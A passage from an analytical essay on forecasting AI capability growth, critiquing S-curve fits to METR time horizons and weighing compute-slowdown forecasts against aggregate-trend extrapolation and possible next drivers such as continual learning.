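K / (1 + e^−(t − m))

where K is the technique's ceiling, t is the year and m is the year in which it reaches half of its ceiling. In the "on time" column below, the ceilings are 10, 100 and 1,000, and the halfway points fall in years 5, 10 and 15. The "late" column delays the largest technique by five years. The "equal ceilings" column keeps the original dates but gives every technique a ceiling of 10.

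| Year | On time | Late | Equal ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 67 | 60 | 15 |
| 15 | 609 | 116 | 25 |
| 20 | 1,103 | 610 | 30 |

When the successors arrive on time, the total grows about tenfold every five years until year 15, which is close to a straight line on a logarithmic graph. It then levels off because no fourth technique follows. With the delay, the total in year 15 is less than a fifth of its on-time value. With equal ceilings, the total grows linearly, by about 10 every five years.

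The exponential therefore comes from the ceilings and dates chosen for the example. A forecaster who extends a trend because one technique has always replaced another is assuming that the next one will also arrive on schedule, with a much higher ceiling. S-curves alone don't make that likely. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, cites the airspeed record as a case where the succession ended. Three or four generations of engines raised the record to about 3,500 km/h, and then nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to develop the next one.

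### How other technologies behaved

Clayton Christensen tested Foster's idea on the history of the disk drive industry. In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part I* (1992), which covers the components inside a drive, he found that some firms got far more performance than others out of the same component technology, so a firm whose progress had stalled could still be far from any natural limit. He suggested that firms sometimes cause a technology's progress to stall by forecasting that it is maturing. Firms that switched aggressively to new components gained no strategic advantage over firms that kept improving the old ones. *Part II* (1992) found that newcomers had an edge only when there was a change in architecture, the way the components fit together.

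Foster plotted performance against the effort put into a technique, while forecasters usually plot it against the date. If developers move their effort elsewhere, a graph against the date flattens even when the technique could still improve a lot. Something like this probably happened to OpenAI's pretraining before it recovered in 2026. An S-curve fitted to the flat years would have put the ceiling near GPT-4's level.

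In 2005, Sood and Tellis compared 14 technologies from four markets. Contrary to the single S-curve, the technologies usually improved in irregular steps, with long periods of no improvement followed by sharp gains. In lighting, gas discharge lamps stagnated and fell behind arc discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas discharge ahead again. A model in which every technique flattens once and permanently does not fit this recovery or the one in pretraining.

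### A two-part model of the time horizon

The most detailed attempt to apply stacked S-curves to AI is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026). It argues that METR's time horizons grew through two technologies in turn. Larger models and more data improved the base models until scaling became too expensive, and training models to reason then kept the time horizons growing. On this view, METR's exponential forecast amounts to predicting that more breakthroughs will follow.

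Their formula for a model's 50% time horizon is

horizon = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d) · s)

Here d is the model's release date, b is base capability and r is reasoning capability. Both b and r are sigmoid curves that rise from 0 to 1 over time. The switch s is 1 for a reasoning model and 0 for any other, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes. If γ₁ · b is 30 minutes and γ₂ · r is 4, the horizon is 30 minutes without reasoning and 150 minutes with it. Ge and colleagues multiply the two parts because reasoning depends on a strong base model and makes that model much more useful.

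They used METR's results for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, on 170 tasks. They chose the parameters that made the recorded successes and failures most likely. The fitted base curve reached its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, on 21 November 2024. The fitted reasoning curve reached its inflection point on 6 June 2026, four months after publication. A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, so reasoning's contribution could at most double after that. The combined forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened.

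Ge and colleagues did not present this as a rigorous forecast. They called continued exponential growth plausible, said that data alone could not rule out either outcome, and left it to others to judge whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning was coming. The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

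Little data supports the estimated inflection date for the base models. If we count Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a reasoning model, the last of the 15 models without reasoning came out on 22 October 2024, a month before that date. For later models, the data show only the product of the base horizon and the reasoning multiplier. We can't tell from METR's results whether a horizon of 150 minutes is a base of 30 multiplied by 5 or a base of 50 multiplied by 3. The claim that base models slowed after November 2024 therefore rests mainly on the assumed shape of the curves.

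### What the fit errors measure

Ge and colleagues used mean squared error to compare how well five curves fit the measured horizons. Judging by their size, the errors appear to be in minutes squared, so the last column shows their square roots, which give a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One sigmoid | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoids | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
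| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both splines (flexible curves) | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

Squared error in minutes depends almost entirely on the latest models, which limits the support the table seems to give a plateau. Predicting ten minutes for a model with a one-minute horizon adds 81 to the sum of squares, while missing a 150-minute horizon by 10% adds 225. The single sigmoid was fitted to minimise this error. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, where a tenfold miss counts equally at any length, so its curve was bound to look worse in the table.

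The last row shows how much the fitting method matters. Two exponentials multiplied in this way include METR's exponential as a limiting case, because the reasoning term disappears as γ₂ shrinks towards zero. The more flexible curve's error is more than eight times as large as that of METR's exponential, which would be impossible if both curves had been chosen to minimise the error in the table.

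Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. They also acknowledge that they measured every error on the same models they used for fitting, and that their curves have more parameters than METR's. Two months later, Epoch AI instead compared its eight curves on models left out of the fit.

### Why a product of sigmoids cannot speed up

Ge and colleagues also prove that a plain product of k sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points first grows exponentially, keeps growing until the last inflection point, and then levels off. They say this pattern matches METR's data.

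A plain product can't match the acceleration of 2024, however. The growth rate of any quantity is the slope of its logarithm, and for a product f of sigmoids σ,

ln f(x) = ln σ(x − α) + ln σ(x − 2α) + … + ln σ(x − kα)

slope of ln σ(u) = 1 − σ(u), which only falls as u rises

Here x is time and α is the gap between inflection points. Each sigmoid adds almost 1 to the growth rate long before its inflection point, one half at that point, and almost nothing long afterwards. With three sigmoids, the growth rate starts near 3 and declines to 2, then 1, then 0. A curve whose growth rate never rises is called log-concave. The sum stays log-concave whatever the ceilings, speeds or dates, because each sigmoid's contribution to the growth rate always falls. Ge and colleagues mention that the base of the exponential shrinks during this phase, but log-concavity also rules out any speed-up.

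A plain product also makes the odd assumption that a new technique speeds up progress most at the very beginning, because a sigmoid's percentage growth is fastest when its value is close to zero. Reasoning would therefore have sped up AI progress most in 2019, five years before o1. In a sum like Kurzweil's, a new technique makes no visible difference until it's large enough to compete with the old one, and the total can speed up at that point.

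METR's record appears to speed up. Korenblit fitted two connected lines to the data and found a break in early 2024, with ability rising by 0.41 units a year before it and 3.14 units a year after it. But a single straight line fitted almost as well, and Korenblit called the result "a lean, not a clear win."

Some of the shape of the time-horizon trend also comes from the benchmark itself. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard METR's 228 tasks are for AI and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models crossed this easier range between GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5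 Sonnet, at about 30. If Nguyen and Fithian are right, progress up to October 2024 was slower than the horizons suggest and the later acceleration was larger, so a log-concave curve would fit even worse.

The formula that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data can speed up because the "1 +" in the brackets means it isn't a plain product. Suppose γ₂ is 100 and r rises tenfold at each step, from 0.0001 to 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The bracket then goes from 1.01 to 1.1, 2 and 11, growing by 9%, 82% and 450%. The switch s adds a jump when the first reasoning model appears. This formula describes a new driver more sensibly than a plain product does, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

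No theorem is needed to show that the model plateaus, because any formula built from a fixed number of sigmoids with fixed ceilings has a maximum. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the idea of a plateau is "baked into" their model, so the fit can suggest when a plateau would come but isn't evidence that one will.

### The forecast against later models

The single sigmoid failed quickly. Its ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, which Ge and colleagues put at 6 June 2025. METR measured time horizons of about 30 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 and 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. If growth between them was steadily exponential, the time horizon at the inflection point was roughly 110 minutes, which puts the ceiling at around 3.6 hours. Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, was already above that at 4.8 hours, although its uncertainty interval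 was wide.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the paper, with a horizon of about 12 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that capping task length at eight hours would lower 50% horizons by 10 to 15%, which would still leave Opus 4.6 above 10 hours. Even the bottom of the model's uncertainty interval, 5.3 hours, is well above 3.6 hours. METR later estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more.

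Alexander lists the paper first among forecasts that mistook a continuing trend for a sigmoid about to flatten. The United Nations also kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to level off, and official forecasts kept predicting the same for growth in solar power. His chart compares the paper's forecast with the next AI model released, which did not match it. His criticism works well against models that use a single sigmoid.

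The two-part forecast is harder to judge because it stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, the 5-hour frontier of January would reach about 9 hours by 3 July, and the two-part curve should have been at or below that level. Mythos Preview exceeded that level by spring, before the curve had begun to flatten, so the forecast was too low. METR's old exponential was also too low, because neither curve allowed for growth as fast as that of early 2026.

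METR's original plot ends with Mythos in May 2026, so it can't show whether horizons flattened after July. GPT-6 Astra's September record on Epoch's index and the continued growth reported from METR's November evaluations are both evidence against a plateau in the second half of 2026. However, METR's new results are hard to join to the old series because they use longer tasks.

The forecast for base models has fared worse. A sigmoid keeps slowing after its inflection point, but OpenAI's log-perplexity began falling much faster in February 2026, the month the paper appeared. This kind of plateau forecast can fail even if nobody invents anything new, because an old driver of progress can speed up again.

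### Why early data barely constrain a ceiling

Ge and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve as METR to nearly the same horizons, but they put the inflection point in the past, while METR put it far in the future. The two logistic curves below show why the data allow either result. Both start at 1 and nearly double every year at first, but one has a ceiling of 500 and the other 5,000.

| Year | Ceiling of 500 | Ceiling of 5,000 |
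|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 15.5 | 16.0 |
| 8 | 170 | 244 |
| 12 | 446 | 2,252 |
| 20 | 500 | 4,976 |

The curves differ by less than 3% in year 4 and tenfold by year 20. A forecaster in year 4 would have to measure capability to within a couple of percent to tell them apart, but METR's interval for Opus 4.6 spanned more than a factor of ten.

We can work out how much information about the ceiling the early data contain. A logistic curve h with ceiling K satisfies

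h = A · e^(rt) · (1 − h/K)

where A and r are constants, and A · e^(rt) is the exponential that the curve follows at first. The shortfall from that exponential is h/K, the share of the ceiling already reached. At 15.5 out of 500, the shortfall is 3%. If a typical measurement is off by 30%, a single one can't reveal the ceiling until the curve is about a third of the way there. Many measurements would average out some of the noise, but the forecaster also has to estimate A and r from the same data, and a slightly lower growth rate can look just like the beginning of a plateau.

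*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) shows the same problem in METR's actual results, using models up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Moss fitted four curves to the growth of ability over time, and all fit about equally well. The table gives the average date at which each predicts a 50% horizon of one month and one of 125 years, which some forecasters associate with fully automated programming.

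| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizon) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The power law can bend towards faster or slower growth, and on these data it bent towards faster growth. A forecaster who allows for acceleration but not for a ceiling will therefore find some acceleration, but the curve with a ceiling fits just as well and almost never reaches a month. The long-range forecast depends mainly on which shape is chosen, and much less on the data.

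When Moss added older models to the data, the four shapes still fit about equally well. In the discussion of Moss's post, a METR researcher had guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole record back to 2019. The longer record also showed a visible bend that no single smooth curve fit easily. More history can therefore make the problem harder when the driver changes partway through, because data from before the change are little help in estimating the new driver's ceiling.

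A forecaster usually needs information from outside the curve to estimate its ceiling. Alexander points out that an epidemic's ceiling depends on how many people can still catch the disease, and that an engineer could have calculated the top speed of a ramjet. He thinks forecasters understand some of the process behind AI progress, such as the cost of data centres, but not how long researchers will keep finding new methods.

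For a trend that nobody understands at all, he suggests Lindy's law, by which the median time until a trend changes equals the time since it last changed. If that is T years, the chance of a change within the next x years is

x / (T + x)

Alexander counts seven years of AI scaling, starting in 2019, which gives a 22% chance of a change within two years. But the capability trend appears to have changed in 2024, about two years before he wrote. Counting from 2024, the same rule gives a 50% chance of a change within two years, and that change could be in either direction.

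## Limits of single drivers against the aggregate trend

A curve's ceiling is hard to estimate from early data, so forecasters need other evidence. A bottom-up forecast is based on estimates of how much further each driver can grow. A top-down forecast extends the aggregate capability trend without modelling its drivers.

The bottom-up argument is that progress has come from a short list of inputs, each with a limit that someone can estimate. RL compute can grow faster than total training compute only until it makes up most of that total. Spending on long answers has to stop rising near what a person would charge for the same work. Training runs can also get only so long. Epoch AI estimates that frontier runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and that longer runs supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. It calculates that runs of more than about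 nine months stop making economic sense, and that developers will reach that length around 2027. If training compute grows fourfold a year and longer runs contribute a factor of 1.4, growth drops to 2.9-fold a year when runs stop lengthening, unless developers add chips faster. Once progress reaches several of these limits, the trend can continue only if a driver that nobody has listed takes over.

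The top-down argument for extrapolating the aggregate trend is that a new driver has already taken over from older ones. In early 2024, a forecaster listing the known drivers would have included larger models, more text and better algorithms, but probably not long reasoning trained by RL. The trend then sped up. A forecast based only on known drivers will be too low whenever a new one arrives in time to sustain the trend. But there have been few such switches, and the airspeed record shows that new drivers can stop arriving.

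### Why the total can be smoother than its parts

Developers put compute where the next unit brings the largest gain, so one driver may stall because another now offers a larger gain for the same compute. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, explained pretraining's flat years this way. In a post quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, he wrote that pretraining wasn't dead, "it's just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns." With log-linear returns, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, so each such gain takes ten times as much compute as the last.

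Suppose a tenfold increase in either pretraining or RL compute adds 10 points. A developer has so far used 100 units on pretraining and 1 on RL.

| Next 10 points | Extra compute through pretraining | Extra compute through RL | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 900 | 9 | RL |
| Second | 900 | 90 | RL |
| Third | 900 | 900 | Equal |
| Fourth, if the third came from RL | 900 | 9,000 | Pretraining |

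The developer gains the first 20 points with 99 units, without increasing pretraining. A graph of pretraining alone would be flat, even though its returns hadn't changed. The next 20 points take 1,800 units, half of them for pretraining. McGrew's remark therefore partly supports both sides, since the developer does return to pretraining, but only once the easy gains from RL have run out.

The figures for OpenAI fit this account. Josh You told Transformer that the company had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. Pretraining GPT-5 at the scale implied by earlier GPT models would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for about three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments. Greenblatt, like Epoch, took GPT-5 as a sign that OpenAI expected more from further RL than from further pretraining. Pretraining did resume in 2026, as McGrew's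 remark implied, but the new chips and the backlog of research that arrived around then could also explain it.

Reallocating compute can also make the slowdown from a real limit more gradual. In the earlier illustrative formula, 3 · ln(pretraining compute) + 2 · ln(RL compute), capability rises by 6.9 points a year if total compute grows fourfold annually and the developer splits it optimally. Suppose pretraining then hits a hard ceiling. If the developer puts all new compute into RL, capability rises by 4.3 points in the first year, 3.0 in the second and about 2.8 a year after that. Without the reallocation, the yearly gain would have dropped to 2.8 points at once. A smooth aggregate trend is therefore weak evidence that no driver has reached its limit, because the full slowdown can take a year or two to appear.

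### The slowdown forecasts

In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argue that nobody will pay for a thousandfold increase in compute at once, because the returns are too uncertain. Investors will more likely pay for about a tenfold increase, see what the resulting products earn, and decide whether to continue. Each round takes longer than the last because larger orders require things that take longer to build.

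| What the company needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

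Edelman and Ho's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute investment adds about a year of lead time, although a later passage in their article implies eight months. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times delay this to around 2035. The delay applies to a company's whole stock of compute, so Edelman and Ho thought training compute might still grow fivefold a year for another one to two years if companies gave training a larger share. They also mention that xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, so lead times aren't fixed.

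Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what slower compute growth would do to METR's measure. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments that also need compute. If compute grows at a steady rate for long enough, so do algorithmic quality and the horizon. This gives

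future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

The growth rates are logarithmic, so if compute starts taking twice as long to double, the horizon's doubling time goes from seven months to fourteen. In a check using models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay the same, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, with some flattening at the top.

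In a forecast using OpenAI's own spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028, and a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success the delay is seven years, because more of the growth needed comes after the slowdown. If the flattening in the data is real, the delays are much longer, and even a one-week horizon at 50% success is delayed by seven years instead of two.

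Ord expects an appreciable slowdown from 2027, based on the returns to compute rather than its supply. According to a similar forecast posted on LessWrong in early 2026, doublings every three and a half months were a temporary effect of scaling up RL, and growth would return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. Even then, two years at the faster pace would leave horizons permanently about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been.

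### A straight line for comparison

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and use it for what they call a naive extrapolation. On their scale, frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Extending this trend for three years gives about 4.4 units in October 2028.

They translate this into a time horizon of 17 weeks (interval 2.6 to 30). These appear to be calendar weeks of 168 hours each, because their formula converts 4.4 units to roughly 1,900 hours, or nearly a year of full-time work. By the same formula, the line reaches a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, during 2027. Whitfill and colleagues forecast that milestone about six years later if progress slows. Even without a slowdown, their forecast is two years later, because they extended METR's older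 and slower growth rate.

Ho and colleagues warn that their method ignores the drivers of the trend. Slower compute growth could flatten it, and AI help with research could steepen it. They also tested how the method would have handled the arrival of reasoning models, choosing a starting date they considered close to the worst possible. A line fitted at the start of September 2024, just before o1-preview, gave forecasts that were slightly too low over the following year.

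### Which forecasts have come due

A forecast is wrong if its date passes without the event happening. Before then, we can check only whether it is on course and whether its premises still hold.

Two of the forecasts that have come due predicted faster progress than occurred. In one, Greenblatt thought a large increase in RL might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Developers did scale RL up greatly, but no large jump followed, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months after that date. Bottom-up forecasts can also overestimate progress, because a forecaster may know how fast an input will grow without knowing how much that growth will yield.

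The second is the fast scenario in *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast from the AI Futures Project. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the scenario had models completing software tasks that take people months by now. He compares this with Benjamin Todd's estimate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours. Unlike a straight-line extrapolation, the scenario assumed that growth would keep getting faster.

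The other forecasts are still open:

| Forecast | Comes due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt: two-week horizon | start of 2028 | ahead of his line by spring 2026 |
| LessWrong post: seven-month doublings | 2026 or 2027 | no slowing by spring 2026, unclear since |
| Ho and colleagues: 4.4 units | October 2028 | slightly ahead of their line |
| Ord: appreciable slowdown | from 2027 | too early to score |
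| Whitfill and colleagues: one-month horizon | 2033 | slowdown not expected until about 2028 |
| Edelman and Ho: trillion-dollar cluster | around 2035 | too early to score |

Greenblatt expected horizons to double about every 170 days and reach two weeks around the start of 2028. If two weeks means 80 working hours, his forecast implies horizons of 4.7 hours in early February 2026 and about 6 hours at the start of April. Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 or more, were both well above that. His forecast was too cautious for 2026 but could still be right for 2028, since getting from 16 hours in April 2026 to 80 hours in January 2028 takes only one doubling every nine months.

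The LessWrong forecast was also too low for the start of 2026. If Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 289 minutes in November 2025 had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about 8 hours by April 2026, half of what METR measured for Mythos Preview. The second half of the year has no comparable series because Kinniment and colleagues used a new set of tasks in November 2026.

We can test the straight line by converting it to points on Epoch's index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale and 20 points apart on the index, so 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. Starting from GPT-5's score of 150, the line reaches 164 in September 2026, with a range from about 161.5 to 167. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, at the top of that range.

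### What has happened to the premises

The slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues predict isn't due yet, but recent estimates already cast doubt on one of their premises. They assume that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, and in their data for OpenAI the two rose at nearly the same rate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Horizons should then have grown about fourfold a year as well, but the LessWrong estimate is tenfold. The task suite may distort that comparison, since Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of task length do not mean equal increases in difficulty. The new driver probably increased how much horizons grew for a given increase in compute. Slower compute growth could still slow horizon growth, but from a faster starting rate than Whitfill and colleagues assumed.

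Edelman and Ho's argument depends partly on investors' hesitation, and investors have less reason to hesitate than in 2025. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in a year, from $13 billion to over $40 billion. Anthropic's grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in a single quarter. The argument also depends on how long chip factories take to build, and higher revenue doesn't make them much quicker to build. OpenAI's fourfold growth in computing power doesn't refute Edelman and Ho's 2.2-fold figure either, because their figure measures dollars, while the fourfold figure includes better hardware.

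The record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of Epoch's posts, includes a forecast that no site will be meaningfully larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, after which the record should return to trend. A flat record in early 2027 would therefore be poor evidence that compute growth had ended.

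Ord predicts a slowdown in 2027, but METR's November study of Anthropic found no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR has little confidence in that conclusion because it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the study. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Both forecasts could hold, since growth could slow without a bottleneck at Anthropic.

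### When every driver needs chips

Switching drivers helps only if the new one doesn't need the resource that ran short. Pretraining, RL, long answers and research experiments all need chips. In the two-driver formula, if growth in total compute falls from fourfold to twofold a year, growth in capability falls from 6.9 points a year to 3.5, however the developer divides the compute.

A shared input makes it much more likely that all the drivers stall together. If three drivers each have an independent 20% chance of stalling in a given year, the chance that all three do is 0.8%. An additional 10% chance of a chip shortage that stops all of them raises it to about 11%. Past switches between drivers are little help in estimating the chance of such a shortage, because deep learning and reasoning models both gave developers new ways to use more compute, and neither had to make up for an end to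 growth in compute.

For a while, a company can increase its RL compute faster than the world's chip supply grows by giving RL a larger share of training compute, giving training a larger share of its total compute, and acquiring a larger share of the world's chips. These shares reach their limits at very different times. If a company's total compute doubles every year while its training compute grows fivefold, training's share rises from 10% to 63% in two years. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI's grew fourfold. At those rates, a company with a tenth of the world's chips would take eight years to acquire all of them.

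Growth in the supply of new chips has already slowed. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, though they aren't statistically significant. Yet the capability trend steepened in 2024, just after chip growth fell. Chip sales are evidently a poor guide to the next year of progress, partly because companies take time to put new chips to use and partly because the leading companies were increasing their share of the supply.

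Forecasters disagree most about how much progress would continue if compute stopped growing. Ho and colleagues estimate that with training compute held fixed, better algorithms alone would still add about 0.3 of the current 0.55 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5). In Whitfill and colleagues' model, this algorithmic progress would also fade, because finding better algorithms takes ever more experimental compute. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result only slightly, with halved compute growth cutting horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

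By contrast, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, argues that AI systems doing AI research could well keep accelerating progress without more hardware. METR's findings at Anthropic lend this some support. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae, it also estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of that acceleration.

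Few people expected an acceleration that large. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Neither METR's study nor Imas and Garicano's rival explanation, which stresses spending, covers a period in which a leading company's compute stopped growing, so the disagreement over what would happen then remains unresolved.

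### How much weight each method deserves

The choice between the two methods depends mostly on the length of the forecast. Over about a year, the aggregate trend has missed by only a few index points, even when Ho and colleagues started the test right at a switch between drivers. Many of the data centres for that period already exist or are under construction, so a bottom-up forecaster would expect little change in compute growth. Over five years or more, the choice of method can shift a milestone's predicted date by half a decade, and limits such as the four to five years needed for a new chip factory have time to constrain growth. At that range I would give the bottom-up forecast more weight, but with a wide margin for later drivers that the forecaster can't yet identify.

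The effect of a limit on one driver also depends on how many others are contributing. In 2023 most gains came from pretraining, so a limit there threatened most of the growth. By late 2026, pretraining, RL and inference were all contributing. In the illustrative formula, a hard ceiling on pretraining eventually removes 60% of the growth, so progress slows substantially but continues.

How a limit changes a forecast also depends on whether it is physical or economic. Transistor leakage was a physical limit that higher spending couldn't remove. The nine-month limit on training runs is economic, and developers can get around it by using more chips at once. Chip factory capacity falls in between, because more spending can expand it, but only after several years. A physical limit justifies a firm ceiling for that driver, while an economic one justifies a lower growth rate until prices or methods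 change.

If all the current drivers depend on the same scarce input, a forecaster should treat them as one driver. Separate forecasts for pretraining, RL and inference would then wrongly seem independent, and a single forecast of chip supply would be more useful. The top-down method regains some of its advantage if AI-assisted research can raise capability without a matching increase in chips. So far, the evidence for this is stronger on tasks that a program can check. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

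## What could drive progress next

A forecaster can look for the next driver among the methods developers are already trying, though it may be one that researchers haven't invented yet. In 2024, RL on reasoning had four properties that let it lift the whole capability trend, and checking for those properties is a useful way to assess its possible successors.

A candidate for the next driver of progress needs an input that developers can keep increasing, as they did with the number of graded attempts in RL. That input should take up only a small share of current spending, so that developers can multiply it cheaply, as they could with early RL. Someone should also have measured how much increasing the input helps, preferably over a factor of ten or more. Finally, the input needs room to grow before it reaches a limit, such as the supply of chips or the time people have to check results.

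### Continual learning

Continual learning would let a deployed language model keep updating its weights from use. Weights normally stay fixed after release, so unlike an accountant, a model that spends a week on a client's books has to reread its notes to recall that work the following week. Rereading uses tokens every time, and only a limited amount of text fits in the model's context window.

Several obstacles make it hard for models to keep learning after deployment. Training on new material can overwrite old skills (catastrophic forgetting). Everyday work rarely comes with a reliable score, so it is hard to tell which experiences a model should learn from. Providers serve many customers from one set of weights because this is much cheaper than keeping a separate set for each, but updating shared weights on every customer's work could leak private information. Developers would also have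 to keep testing a model for safety as it changed.

The strongest recent measurements are of a substitute for updating a model's weights, in which the model learns through its notes, files and context. They come from *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark built by ByteDance's AI research group, Seed. The Seed researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks. It either worked continuously, keeping its files and feedback, or made six separate two-hour attempts from scratch, of which only the best counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points out of 100 and the restarts 36.1, so accumulated experience added about 7 points over the best of six fresh attempts.

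On 42 tasks, the researchers also compared context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of 200,000 and 1 million tokens. The larger window was ahead by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve. If forgetting had become more of a handicap as the history got longer, the gap should have widened. Within a single day's work, files and notes seem to make up for a shorter memory fairly well. The case for updating weights depends on lessons that carry over from one job to the next over months, which these experiments didn't test.

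Continual learning easily passes two of the tests, because developers could collect enormous amounts of experience and currently put little of it into the weights of deployed models. But its return has not been measured. Forecasters would need to know how a model's capability changes with the amount of experience it has absorbed, on old skills as well as new ones.

### Long interaction with real tasks

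The full *EdgeBench* suite has 134 tasks. Of these, 39 are in science and machine learning, 36 in software, 19 in optimisation, 19 in professional office work, 13 in formal mathematics and 8 in games. Human experts' recorded effort averaged 57.2 hours per task. An agent works in its own copy of the files, where it can run tests and simulations. It can also submit its work to a separate program, which scores it against hidden criteria and returns feedback. Five models each made three 12-hour runs on every task.

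| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

The Seed researchers claim a scaling law for these averages:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here t is the hours of interaction, S is the best score so far, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time when the score reaches half the ceiling, and β sets the steepness. The S-curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to RL compute has the same form when the starting score is zero.

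The researchers explain the shape by treating a task as a network of parts, in which solving one part helps solve its neighbours. Progress is slow at first because few parts have been solved, and it slows again at the end because few remain. It depends on the logarithm of time because each step up in difficulty multiplies the searching required. The law holds only for averages, and on a single task an agent may make no progress for hours and then improve suddenly.

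For every model, the curve accounts for at least 99.7% of the variation in the average score over 12 hours. It fits 28-hour runs on 80 tasks and 72-hour runs on 18 tasks almost as well. A fit to only the first 6.5 hours predicted the remaining scores with a typical error of less than one point.

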